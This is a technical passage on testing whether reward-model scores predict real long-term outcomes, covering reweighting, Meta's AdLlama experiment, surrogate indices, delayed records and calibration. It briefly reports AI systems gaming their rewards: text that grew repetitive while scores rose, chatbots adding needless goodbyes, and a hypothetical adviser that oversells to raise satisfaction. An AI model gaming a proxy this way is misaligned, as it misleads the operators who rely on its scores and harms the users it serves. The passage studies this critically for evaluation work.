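For paid subscriptions, the observational estimate even had the wrong sign. In the experiment, one extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners with an ad-free subscription by 0.14 percentage points. The control-group data suggested that more ads led to fewer subscriptions, which was also plausible, since more ads might put people off the service before they formed a habit. The experiment also showed that the loss of listening grew for over a year, to about three times its size in the first month or two.

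The adviser's logs could mislead in a similar way. Claimants whose cases are going badly ask more questions, so long conversations will precede many losses even if every answer helped. Matching on age, region and type of benefit would not remove this bias. Sigerson and colleagues report that the workshop participants broadly agreed that such bias is to be expected. However, two organisations had found that predictions built from observational data usually led to the same launch decisions as real long-term results. Logs can therefore help an operator decide which policies to test, but they are weak evidence about harm to a particular group.

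### Why reweighting fails for long text

Reweighting has an advantage over matching. A language model picks its words partly at random, and the probabilities depend only on the conversation so far. Among claimants with identical conversations, chance alone decides who gets which response. Conversations are almost never identical, but the operator can give each logged response the weight

W = (probability that the new policy writes it) / (probability that the old policy wrote it)

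and take the average of W × Y as an estimate of the loss rate under the new policy.

This works well when there are few possible responses. Suppose the adviser could send only the short or the long reply to the review letter, and the old policy sent the short one 20% of the time while the new policy would send it 80% of the time. Out of 10,000 logged replies, the 2,000 short ones get a weight of 4 and the 8,000 long ones a weight of 0.25. Analysts measure how much information is left with the effective sample size:

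ESS = (sum of W)² / (sum of W²) = 10,000² / 32,500 ≈ 3,100

The log is about as informative as 3,100 claimants who had used the new policy, which may well be enough.

In free text, the weight is a product over tokens, the words and word fragments the model writes one at a time. If the new policy were 5% less likely to write each token of a 200-token response, the weight would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If it were 5% more likely, the weight would be about 17,000, so a handful of responses with such large weights would determine the whole estimate.

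Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether smoothing the weights solves this. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies: a Llama model that supplied the log, an exact copy of it, a larger Llama model, a version with a different system prompt, and one told to be unhelpful. For the three policies that differed from the logging policy, smoothing raised the effective sample size from below 1% to over 80%. But the reweighted estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs of policies correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

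The effective sample size measures how even the weights are, and it says nothing about whether the log contains the right responses. In the extreme case, an analyst could set every weight to 1. The effective sample size would be 100%, and the estimate would simply be the old policy's average outcome. Landesberg and Narayan therefore look at a region of typical responses that covers a share α of what the new policy writes, and ask what share β of the old policy's responses falls in it. They prove that the standard error of a reweighted estimate is at least

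σα / √(βn) × √(1 + χ²)

where n is the number of logged responses, σ the smallest amount of noise in the outcome within the region, and χ² the mismatch between the two policies there. They set α at 0.9. For the larger Llama model β was 19%, so poor coverage alone roughly doubles the minimum error (0.9/√0.19 ≈ 2.1). The mismatch within the region does the rest, and the total is about 24 times σ/√n. For the policy with a different system prompt it is about 60 times. More data would help, but to offset a factor of 24 the operator would need 576 times as many logged responses.

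The probabilities were also unreliable. Before any smoothing, the exact copy should have had an effective sample size near 100%, but it had 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect this was caused by differences in how the software splits text into tokens and by variation in the model provider's interface.

Their remedy is to have the new policy write fresh responses to the same prompts and score those, which ordered about 94% of pairs correctly. This was possible because their "outcome" was a rating from a stronger language model, GPT-5. Real outcomes can't be obtained this way, because nobody can look up whether a claimant kept the benefit after a response the claimant never received. Reweighting remains an option for real outcomes when the outputs are short, the choices come from a fixed menu, or the policies are nearly the same. In most other cases the operator has to use the new policy with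 real people.

### AdLlama: a reward trained on behaviour and tested at random

Meta has done this with a reward model trained on what people did. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. Advertisers on Facebook had long been able to enter several versions of an ad and let the system test them, so the team had pairs of ads with the same image, title and target audience that differed only in the main text. The team counted the text with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as the preferred one in each pair.

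Pairing removes much of the confounding, because a restaurant's ad is never compared with an estate agent's. Some may remain, since the feature shifts delivery towards better versions as it tests them, and the people who saw one text may therefore have differed from those who saw the other.

The team trained a reward model on about 7 million pairs, in the same way as a model trained on raters' choices. It picked the better text in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, against 50% for guessing. They then used it to train a small language model, and added a length penalty because the language model had begun to write longer and longer ads. After enough training, the reward model's score kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The team used a small number of human ratings and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose an earlier version of the language model.

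They called the result AdLlama and tested it for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got the same model without the reinforcement learning. For each advertiser, the team counted clicks on all ads created during the test that aimed to get a response, whether or not the advertiser used the suggestions.

- The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 13%.
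- Advertisers created 18.5% more versions of their ads, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, but no more ads.

The team assigned advertisers to the tools at random, so the result cannot be due to better advertisers choosing the better tool. A reward model that was barely better than chance on single pairs still improved real behaviour, which is further evidence that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to a reward model's value. But the experiment measures the effect of offering the tool, which may include more than better wording. For example, Facebook's delivery system had more versions to choose from, and so a better chance of finding a good one. Advertisers in both arms also competed for the same viewers' attention, so some of the extra clicks may be ones the other arm lost.

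Clicks are also a stand-in for purchases. Jiang and colleagues write that purchases are usually the true goal, but are so rare that the purchase rate is much noisier than the click rate. The experiment therefore tested the reward against clicks, the same measure that had trained it. A text that attracts curious people who buy nothing would count as a success in both training and the experiment.

### What ten policies can show

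AdLlama tested a single move to a higher reward. Han and colleagues compared ten versions of the Meta AI chatbot before training any policy on Love reactions, which Meta had chosen partly for their link with retention. They had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged its scores from the Love reward model. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the Love rate when each version had gone live in a randomised test.

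This is the right kind of comparison because it compares policies and has a randomised result for each. Ten points are enough to rule out luck. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.99 for the correlation, but it treats the ten policies as independent, and successive versions of one chatbot probably share much of their training. Meta also removed the numbers from the published plot, so readers can't tell how large a change in reactions a given change in score predicts, or whether the score could separate two similar policies.

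More importantly, none of the ten versions had been trained to raise this score. When Meta did train on it, Love reactions still rose, but partly because of the unnecessary goodbyes. The ten points could not have revealed this, because no earlier policy's training had encouraged it to say goodbye too often, and because the outcome measured was the Love reaction itself. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same risk on other platforms. A team might find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 in past experiments, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity would rise, but it would no longer predict day-60 activity as it had before.

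### Noise that looks like agreement

Han and colleagues calculated the scores on separate prompts. Suppose the adviser's operator instead averages the scores of the real conversations in each arm and compares them with the outcomes of the same claimants. If one arm happens to get more simple cases, its average score will be higher and its loss rate lower, even if the two policies are identical. Over many experiments, these chance differences create a false correlation between reward and outcome.

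*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) gives the size of the problem for experiments with n people in each arm:

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + 2Ω/n

Here Ω is the covariance between the two measures across individual people. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) warns that researchers easily confuse the covariance of true effects with that of sampling errors. Larger arms shrink the sampling-error covariance, but more experiments of the same size do not. If no policy had any effect, the correlation across experiments would on average match the correlation across individuals. In the table of simple and hard cases, the correlation between getting a high score and losing the benefit is about −0.12, so a thousand experiments that compared the old policy with itself would also show a correlation of about −0.12.

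Measures of the same behaviour produce much stronger false links. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) plots a short-term and a long-term measure across 96 comparisons at Netflix and shows that shared noise exaggerates the correlation between their estimated effects, most of all in small samples. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), a naive analysis may lead someone to choose a measure that is almost unrelated to the true long-term effects over one that tracks them closely, because the noise in the first measure is more strongly correlated with the noise in the outcome.

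The remedy is to split each experiment. The operator randomly divides the claimants in each arm into two halves, estimates the effect on the reward score from one half, and estimates the effect on the outcome from the other. Both halves share the true effect of the policy, but they contain different people, so an accidental surplus of simple cases in one half has no counterpart in the other. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, use this idea to estimate how much the outcome changes for each unit of change in the score:

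slope = sum of (S₁ × Y₂) / sum of (S₁ × S₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the estimated effects on the score in the two halves of an experiment, Y₂ is the estimated effect on the outcome in the second half, and the sums run over all experiments. Using S₁ × S₂ in the denominator instead of S₁² keeps noise in the scores from shrinking the estimated slope. Bibaut and colleagues show that the estimate approaches the true slope as the number of experiments grows, even if each is small, as long as the policies' effects on the score are not too weak. The operator only has to store the averages for each half.

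To check quickly whether an analysis has the problem, Sigerson and colleagues suggest randomly shuffling the assignments after the fact. This creates placebo experiments with no true effects, so any remaining link between reward and outcome must come from noise.

### How many people an experiment needs

Suppose the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If everyone's outcome is recorded, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

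n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the loss rates under the two policies, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%. For the fall from 10% to 9.6% among all claimants, this is

7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0868) / 0.004² ≈ 87,000

For the rise from 10% to 16% in group B, it is

7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1344) / 0.06² ≈ 490

| | Loss rate, old to new | Needed per arm | In the experiment | Chance of detecting it |
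|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 10% to 9.6% | 87,000 | 10,000 | 16% |
| Group A | 10% to 8% | 3,200 | 8,000 | over 99% |
| Group B | 10% to 16% | 490 | 2,000 | over 99% |

The required sample size depends on the square of the difference, and the difference in group B is 15 times as large as the overall difference. With full records, the experiment would almost certainly detect the benefit to group A and the harm to group B, but would most likely find no significant difference overall.

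Testing the reward model itself requires following more people. Suppose the operator wanted to repeat Meta's ten-policy comparison, measuring wrongful loss instead of Love reactions, and to detect an overall change of 0.4 percentage points for each policy. With 87,000 claimants on each of the ten policies and another 87,000 on the old one, the operator would have to follow almost a million people for six months.

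## Working before the outcomes arrive

A six-month follow-up of claimants can take several months longer when records arrive slowly. An operator who wants an answer sooner has to account for outcomes that have happened but are not yet recorded, and for outcomes that have not happened yet. For example, a claimant may lose the benefit in May but the office may not send the file until August, while another claimant may still be waiting for a review. The operator can correct for late records by using the delays in earlier ones, but has to forecast future outcomes. A new policy can make that forecast wrong in ways that earlier records would not reveal.

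### When "not yet" looks like "no"

An immature outcome is one that will enter the records but has not done so yet. Many systems store only events, such as a purchase or a lost benefit. A person may have no recorded event because nothing happened or because the event has not been recorded yet. Counting everyone without a recorded event as unharmed can therefore miss harms that will appear in the records later.

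Online advertisers have studied this problem closely, because a customer may buy something weeks after clicking on an ad. They call the purchase, or any other action the advertiser wants, a conversion. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, about 59% of conversions arrived on the first day and the rest were spread fairly evenly over the following weeks. A firm that counts after one day therefore misses about 41% of them. Waiting the full 30 days gives correct figures, but only for customers who clicked at least a month ago.

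Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, a paper on advertising at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, write the relation between early and complete figures as a product:

early rate = eventual rate × F(t)

F(t) is the share of all eventual events that have arrived by time t, so dividing the early rate by F(t) gives the eventual rate. This correction is needed because rare events that arrive quickly can produce the same early rate as common events that arrive slowly.

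Suppose the operator of the invented benefits adviser checks the new policy's results at month three (three months after the six-month follow-up ended). By then, 80% of the records that will ever arrive for group A are in, but only 40% for group B. The operator's software counts anyone without a record of loss as still holding the benefit.

| New policy at month three | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
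| True harm | 8% | 16% |
| Capture rate | 90% | 30% |
| Share of eventual records that have arrived | 80% | 40% |
| Harm the operator sees | 5.76% | 1.92% |
| After dividing by the arrived share | 7.2% | 4.8% |

For group B the operator sees 16% × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.92%, so the group with twice the harm appears to have a third as much. Dividing each group's figure by the share of its records that have arrived gives 7.2% for group A and 4.8% for group B, which is what the operator would see once all the records had arrived. Group B still looks safer because the correction accounts only for late records, and 70% of group B's outcomes will never be recorded.

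The operator needs to know what share of each group's records has arrived. Across the whole arm, 6,000 of the 7,800 eventual records have arrived, or 77%. Dividing both groups' figures by 77% would give 7.5% for group A and 2.5% for group B, about half of what group B's complete records would show. To calculate separate shares, the operator also needs to know who belongs to which group, and that information can arrive late too.

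### What the correction assumes

Dividing by 40% assumes that by month three, the record of a lost benefit is as likely to have arrived as the record of a kept one. This may well be false, because an office may take longer to close a disputed case, and someone then has to judge whether the loss was wrongful.

Suppose that only 25% of group B's loss records have arrived under the new policy, instead of the usual 40%. The operator sees 16% × 0.3 × 0.25 = 1.2%, divides by 40%, and estimates that the complete records will show 3.0%. Under the old policy, the complete records would show 10% × 0.3 = 3.0%. If the old policy's loss records arrive at the usual pace, the two policies look identical, and the operator misses the 60% rise in harm.

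Outcome and delay are related in some real data. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, studied purchases and refunds on Taobao, a Chinese shopping app. Customers with high refund rates had shorter and less variable delays than those with low refund rates, perhaps because they were dissatisfied at once or fell under automatic return rules. The data also show that a recorded outcome may not be final. An early count misses both later purchases and later refunds, so it can be too low or too high. A benefit that someone loses and then regains on appeal would cause the same difficulty.

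The operator can relax the assumption by using only earlier claimants who lost the benefit to measure how quickly records arrive. It then has to assume only that loss records arrive as quickly under the new policy as they did before. That assumption could also fail. If the new policy's short answers do not remind people to report a change of address, more letters will go astray and cases will take longer to close.

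The operator's estimate of past delays can also be biased. The records that arrive this month are a convenient sample, but Li and colleagues explain that they are biased because they mix people from different periods. Suppose half of all loss records take one month to arrive and half take two. If the adviser is growing, and 2,000 people lost the benefit last month compared with 1,000 the month before, the operator would receive 1,000 records this month that took one month and 500 that took two. Two thirds of the records would then seem to arrive within a month. Dividing the losses recorded within a month by two thirds, instead of by the true share of one half, would underestimate the eventual harm by a quarter. The operator can avoid this bias by following everyone from a single past month until their records are complete, or by weighting each delay to account for the number of people who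 could have produced it.

### How long to wait

Dividing by a small share magnifies chance variation along with the signal. With complete records, the difference between the two policies in group B would be 4.8% − 3.0% = 1.8 percentage points. The table shows the 95% margin of error on that difference, assuming the operator knows the arrived share exactly.

| Share of group B's records that have arrived | Margin of error, in percentage points |
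|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 |
| 40% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1.2 |

At month three the corrected estimate is right on average, but the operator can't yet rule out chance. Errors in the estimated share of records that have arrived also matter more early on. Mistaking 10% for 15% changes the result by a third, while mistaking 80% for 85% changes it by about 6%. A reasonable rule is to wait until enough records have arrived for the slowest group, even if the overall figure has long been stable.

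### Delayed-feedback models since 2014

The simple division works for group averages. Advertisers want a prediction for every click, and the delay may vary with the product, the customer and the time of day. In 2014 Chapelle, in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed fitting two models together, one for whether a click will ever lead to a conversion and one for how long the conversion will take. For a click that is t days old and has not converted, the model assigns this probability to the silence:

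P(nothing yet) = (1 − p) + p × (1 − F(t))

Here p is the probability of an eventual conversion. The term before the plus sign covers people who will never convert, and the term after it covers people who will convert but have not yet. In Chapelle's version F(t) follows an exponential curve, so 1 − F(t) falls by a constant proportion each day. A click with no conversion counts for little as a "no" at first, and almost fully after a long wait.

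For the benefits adviser, p is the chance that a claimant will ever have a recorded loss, which is 4.8% in group B. At month three, 60% of those losses have yet to be recorded, so the probability that a claimant has no recorded loss is 0.952 + 0.048 × 0.6 = 0.981. A group B claimant with no recorded loss still has a 0.0288/0.981 = 2.9% chance of one appearing later, compared with 1.5% in group A. The lack of a record is weaker evidence of safety in group B, and the model accounts for this difference, but a dashboard would not.

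Exponential curves turned out to be too simple to describe the delays. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, report that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard curve and can change over time. Long tails are a particular problem for an adviser's operator, because the eventual total stays uncertain until the last records arrive.

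Other researchers worked on keeping models up to date. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) compared five ways of training on a constant stream of clicks. One family of methods labels each click "no" at first, adds a second example labelled "yes" if a conversion arrives, and reweights the examples to offset the false negatives. Later methods wait a short time before labelling a click, or make separate predictions for different delays.

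Li and colleagues (2026) train their system on two streams of data. They use recent clicks to estimate how likely a conversion is, and newly arrived conversions only to estimate how long conversions take. In a randomised test on the Kwai advertising system, this raised conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%. This is good evidence that the predictions are useful for selling ads, but revenue could rise even if the estimates for a small group were poor.

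### Forecasting outcomes that have not happened

Correcting for late records tells the operator nothing about a claimant whose review is next month. For that the operator needs a surrogate. Medical researchers have long used surrogates such as blood tests in place of survival, and in 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when this is valid. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, state the condition in a form that allows for people's traits:

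P(Y | S, X, Z) = P(Y | S, X)

Among people with the same traits recorded beforehand (X) and the same surrogate value (S), knowing which policy (Z) they used must not help predict their later outcome (Y).

Using an early measure as a surrogate for a delayed outcome has two main requirements, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024). The policy must affect the outcome only through the surrogate, and no unrecorded factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. On a streaming service, for instance, people with more free time watch more and are more likely to keep their subscription. An analyst who ignores differences in free time will overestimate how much a rise in viewing helps retain subscribers.

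One early measurement rarely captures everything a policy does, so economists combine several into a surrogate index. The analyst takes historical data in which both the early measurements and the later outcome are known, and fits a rule that predicts the outcome:

index = E[Y | S, X] in the historical data

The analyst then applies the rule to everyone in the new experiment:

predicted effect = E[index | new policy] − E[index | old policy]

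Besides random assignment and Prentice's condition, this approach requires comparability, meaning that a given surrogate value must predict the same outcome in the experiment as in the historical data.

For the benefits adviser, the operator might base the index on whether the review form reaches the office on time. Suppose that in past data, half the people whose forms were late wrongly lost the benefit, and nobody whose form was on time did. The index is then 50% for a late form and 0% for an on-time one.

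| | On-time forms, old to new | Predicted loss, old to new |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% to 84% | 10% to 8% |
| Group B | 80% to 68% | 10% to 16% |
| All claimants | 80% to 80.8% | 10% to 9.6% |

If these were the true rates and the office shared its log for everyone, the operator would have the right answer in all three rows within weeks. But an operator who looked only at the overall share of on-time forms would see a slight improvement. The forecast would also fail if the new policy led people to send incomplete forms, because some on-time forms would then result in a loss.

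Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used a surrogate index at *The Boston Globe* to decide which digital subscribers should get a discount. Their first experiment cut the price for randomly chosen subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The team predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading, and used the predictions to choose whom to target. When the true long-term results came in, this targeting rule did better than a rule based on short-term measures alone, and the team could not distinguish its performance from that of a rule based on the true results. The team also says it can rule out large losses from using the index, but Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison had little statistical power.

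### The surrogate paradox

A policy can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when the two have always improved together. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. In an invented example, the operator of a shopping adviser measures satisfaction on the day of purchase and wants to know how many buyers will regret the purchase a month later. In past data, 5% of satisfied buyers and 15% of other buyers regretted it. A new policy raises the share of satisfied buyers from 50% to 70%.

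- Regret under the old policy: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%
- Predicted regret under the new policy: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%

But the new policy raises satisfaction by overselling. More buyers leave happy with products that do not suit them, and regret among satisfied buyers rises to 12%.

- Actual regret under the new policy: 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 15% = 12.9%

The operator expects regret to fall by a fifth, but it rises by more than a quarter. Prentice's condition fails because satisfied buyers' chance of regret depends on which policy advised them.

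A surrogate can correlate highly with the outcome and still lead to harmful treatment choices. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a treatment raises everyone's surrogate by one unit and lowers everyone's outcome by one unit, while a background trait raises both. If the trait's effect is large enough, it largely determines the correlation. When the trait adds ten units to both the surrogate and the outcome, their correlation is 0.94, yet choosing treatments by the surrogate would harm everyone.

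The paradox can also arise when a policy affects groups differently. Bibaut and colleagues describe a change that greatly increases viewing among subscribers who were unlikely to leave and slightly reduces it among those who were likely to leave. Average viewing rises, but more people cancel. This resembles the benefits adviser example, where most claimants gain a little and those at greater risk lose.

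*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives medical examples of a good and a bad surrogate. American regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and later results showed fewer deaths from heart disease. They also approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced plaque in the brain. According to the paper, later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

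Hsiao and colleagues propose calculating how much the link between surrogate and outcome would have to change before an apparent gain concealed a harm. Their method generates many alternative links that differ somewhat from the one in an earlier study, and counts how often the treatment turns out to be harmful. For the shopping adviser, a single equation is enough. The new policy breaks even when 0.7 × r + 0.3 × 15% = 10%, where r is the regret rate among satisfied buyers, which gives r = 7.9%. Overselling would therefore cancel the entire predicted gain if it raised regret among these buyers by only 2.9 percentage points, from 5% to 7.9%. The operator can't determine from this calculation whether such a rise has happened.

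### How often early and late results disagree

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares predicted and measured 63-day effects for 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, each tested against a control group. The predictions used only the first 14 days of data on the same measure. They led to the same statistical conclusion as the measured effects about 95% of the time. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the predictions, 79% were significantly better than the control at 63 days, and none were significantly worse. Netflix would have launched 65% of all the versions that were significantly better.

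The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. About 86.5% of the early predictions were not significant, so if both shares cover the same versions, agreement was at most 92.5%, not 95%. The 63-day outcome was also an average that included the 14 days used to predict it.

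Zhang and colleagues argue that short tests are worthwhile even though they miss a third of the successes, because a company could make up the loss by running about 53% more of them. This makes sense for a company looking for improvements, but it doesn't address harm, since finding more good policies elsewhere does nothing for claimants who lost a benefit under a bad one.

Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe mostly agreed that early and late effects usually have the same sign. Microsoft's researchers had looked for an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. However, effects often change in size. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges first raised daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

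The participants also listed where reversals are more common. Games that push players to spend may earn more at first and then lose the players. Pricing experiments on travel sites can mislead because people book at different times before a trip. The most relevant cases for an AI adviser involve the quality of content:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking, including one against clickbait | About 0.4% more posts seen after a month | Lower activity after two years |
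| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Less time on the site | More time on the site after a year |

In all three cases, a company that trusted the early result would have made the wrong choice. The reversals took between three months and two years to appear, so a 63-day study like Netflix's could have missed them. They also reflect the kind of scope errors we should expect in a reward model trained on quick ratings. It is therefore fair to say that reversals are rare for product changes in general, but that is a weak reason to trust an early result about a system trained to please.

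The workshop's evidence includes Netflix's study, so the two do not provide independent support. The participants thought that published work exaggerates reversals because they make interesting stories, but acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce. They also found that an early version of the outcome itself is often hard to beat as a surrogate, except for infrequent, one-time events such as travel bookings. Losing a benefit is such an event, and few claimants will have had a review within two weeks, so the adviser's operator has no useful early version of the outcome and must rely on something else, such as forms.

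Even when the direction is right, the size of the forecast may be wrong. A linear surrogate index requires treatment effects to follow the same trend over time as ordinary outcomes. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 196 long experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found that they did not (p = 0.000023). One likely reason is that users keep experiencing a change after the early measurements end, as Pandora's listeners kept hearing the extra ads. Hartog and colleagues instead predict the later effect directly from early effects, using the past experiments with the most similar early results. This avoids assuming that individuals behave the same way under every policy, but it requires many finished experiments, which the operator of a new adviser will not have.

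### When training targets the surrogate

Past experiments can show only that a surrogate worked for the changes they tested. If none of the shopping adviser's earlier versions oversold, regret among satisfied buyers would have been 5% under every version, and Prentice's condition would have passed any test on past data. But if overselling is the easiest way to raise satisfaction, training on satisfaction will tend to produce overselling, which breaks the condition.

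This happened in the simulated shop that Liang and colleagues built. Netflix's results are partly relevant, since personalisation algorithms also learn from what users do. But Netflix's surrogate was an earlier measurement of the outcome itself, and it is harder to raise such a measure without also raising the outcome than it is with a rating. The workshop participants generally agreed that a surrogate performs well only among experiments of the same class. A policy newly trained to raise the surrogate may not belong to the same class as earlier policies.

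A reward model can add another assumption. If the model is used to predict an early signal, and that signal is used to predict the six-month outcome, both predictions have to hold. Persson and colleagues make this point about language models that simulate people's reactions in experiments. They also conclude that past data can cast doubt on these assumptions but cannot confirm them for a new intervention, which still needs outcomes from real people.

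The operator can reduce the risk by keeping at least one early measurement out of training. If the benefits adviser learns from ratings, the share of forms that arrive complete and on time remains a fairly independent check. That share loses much of its value as a warning once the operator trains on it too. For each newly trained policy, the operator should also track some of the first users until their real outcomes are known before relying on the surrogate for the rest.

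### Policies retired before their outcomes mature

If an operator replaces its policy as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o in its first year, each policy lasts about ten weeks. Claimants who used a policy in its first week reach their six-month outcome about 16 weeks after the operator replaces it, and those who used it in its last week reach theirs 26 weeks after. These outcomes arrive too late to help decide whether to launch the policy.

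Outcomes that arrive after a policy has been replaced can still show whether the reward model was right. If the policy scored higher than its predecessor but more people in group B lost the benefit, the reward model was wrong about something, and the operator may still be using it, or the ratings behind it, to train new policies. The operator should keep the original random assignments and continue collecting outcomes after the policy is replaced. If both arms move to the same successor on the same day, any later difference between them, beyond chance, still comes from the weeks when they used different policies. The difference will usually be smaller than it would have been after six months on each policy, because the successor may repair some of the damage, though perhaps not for claimants who have already missed a deadline.

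Retiring policies early also distorts the evidence about surrogates. Companies usually stop experiments with very bad early results, as Sigerson and colleagues note, so the experiments that run long enough to check a surrogate are mostly those that started well. Suppose the adviser's operator drops every policy under which fewer forms arrive on time in the first month. The operator will learn how often a good start leads to a bad end, but not how often the dropped policies would have ended well. Following up the people who used those policies provides some of the missing evidence without exposing anyone else to them.

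To learn what six months on a single policy does, the operator has to keep some users on it for six months. The workshop participants thought that even a few such experiments were often worth running, although they require maintaining an old version and withholding a better one from some users. The adviser's experiment should be sized for group B. Detecting a rise from 10% to 16% takes about 490 recorded outcomes from that group in each arm. If the capture rate is 30% and one claimant in five belongs to group B, each arm would need about 8,200 claimants, even if those with recorded outcomes were typical of the group.

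## Linking reward scores to outcomes and testing the link

A reward score ranks responses, but it does not show how many claimants will lose the benefit after each response. Before comparing scores with outcomes, the operator has to convert the scores into predicted outcomes, then check that the conversion still works for each new policy. Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, covers both steps. It resembles a surrogate index, except that the operator collects some outcomes under every new policy to test whether the earlier relationship between scores and outcomes still holds.

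### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of responses from the old policy and find out what happened to the people who received them.
2. Fit a calibration function, a rule that turns a reward score into a predicted outcome.
3. Have each policy answer the same requests, score the answers, convert every score into a predicted outcome, and take the average for each policy.
4. Correct the average using residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes.
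5. Calculate an interval that allows for errors in the calibration function as well as for chance.
6. Collect outcomes for a small random sample under each new policy, and test whether the predictions are right on average.

The sample in step 1 has to be random because the calibration function reproduces whatever mix of outcomes it was fitted on. Landesberg and Narayan tested this with pairs of chatbot answers in which the first answer won about 51% of the time. When they fitted the function on a sample where the first answer won only 30% of the time, their estimates were 0.14 too low on a scale from 0 to 1.

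Real outcomes complicate step 3. A claimant may receive a dozen answers but has only one six-month outcome, so the operator needs one score per claimant, such as the average over all the answers. The operator can run a new policy on old requests, but can't know what the claimants would have asked next, so the scores are more reliable if they come from claimants who used the new policy.

### Fitting the calibration function

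Suppose the operator of the invented benefits adviser follows up 600 claimants who used the old policy, 100 at each of six reward scores, and learns what happened to all of them. A higher score should mean less harm, so the predicted loss rate must not increase as the score rises. Isotonic regression finds the predictions closest to the data, in squared error, that satisfy this constraint.

| Reward score | Observed loss, old policy | Fitted loss | Share of claimants with this score, new policy |
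|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | 16% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| 1.4 | 5% | 5.5% | 30% |
| 1.7 | 6% | 5.5% | 40% |

The algorithm works up from the lowest score and merges neighbours whenever the rate rises. The fall from 16% to 9% needs no merging. The rate then rises to 11%, so the algorithm replaces 9% and 11% with their average, 10%. The 13% at a score of 1.1 is higher than 10%, so it joins the group, and all three scores get 11%. The last two rates, 5% and 6%, merge into 5.5%. Merging never changes the overall average, so the observed and fitted rates both average 10%.

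This method assumes only the curve's direction, which is useful when there are few outcomes. But it treats every movement in the wrong direction as noise. With 100 claimants per score, the rise from 9% to 13% could easily be chance. If the rise persisted among thousands of claimants, the reward model would be ranking some responses incorrectly, and the fitted column would hide this. The operator should therefore look at the observed rates before relying on the fitted ones.

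The function can also include other traits of a response, such as its length. Language models often give long answers higher scores regardless of quality, so Landesberg and Narayan recommend a two-stage version. The first stage fits a smooth curve that predicts the outcome from both score and length. The second ranks the responses by that prediction and applies isotonic regression to the ranks. In their benchmark, adding length raised the share of policy pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%, although the errors in the estimated values grew slightly.

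The operator can now estimate the new policy's loss rate from its scores alone:

0.05 × 16% + 0.25 × 11% + 0.70 × 5.5% = 7.4%

Compared with 10% under the old policy, this looks like a large improvement.

### Correcting the average and its interval

The fitted function will contain some error, and residuals can reveal it, but only if they come from responses that played no part in the fit. Because isotonic regression preserves the average, residuals from the data behind the fit always average exactly zero. The usual solution is to split the sample into five parts, fit the function on four, predict the outcomes in the fifth, and repeat until every response has a prediction from a function fitted without it. The corrected estimate is

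estimated rate = average of f(S) over all scored responses + average of (Y − f₋(S)) over responses with known outcomes

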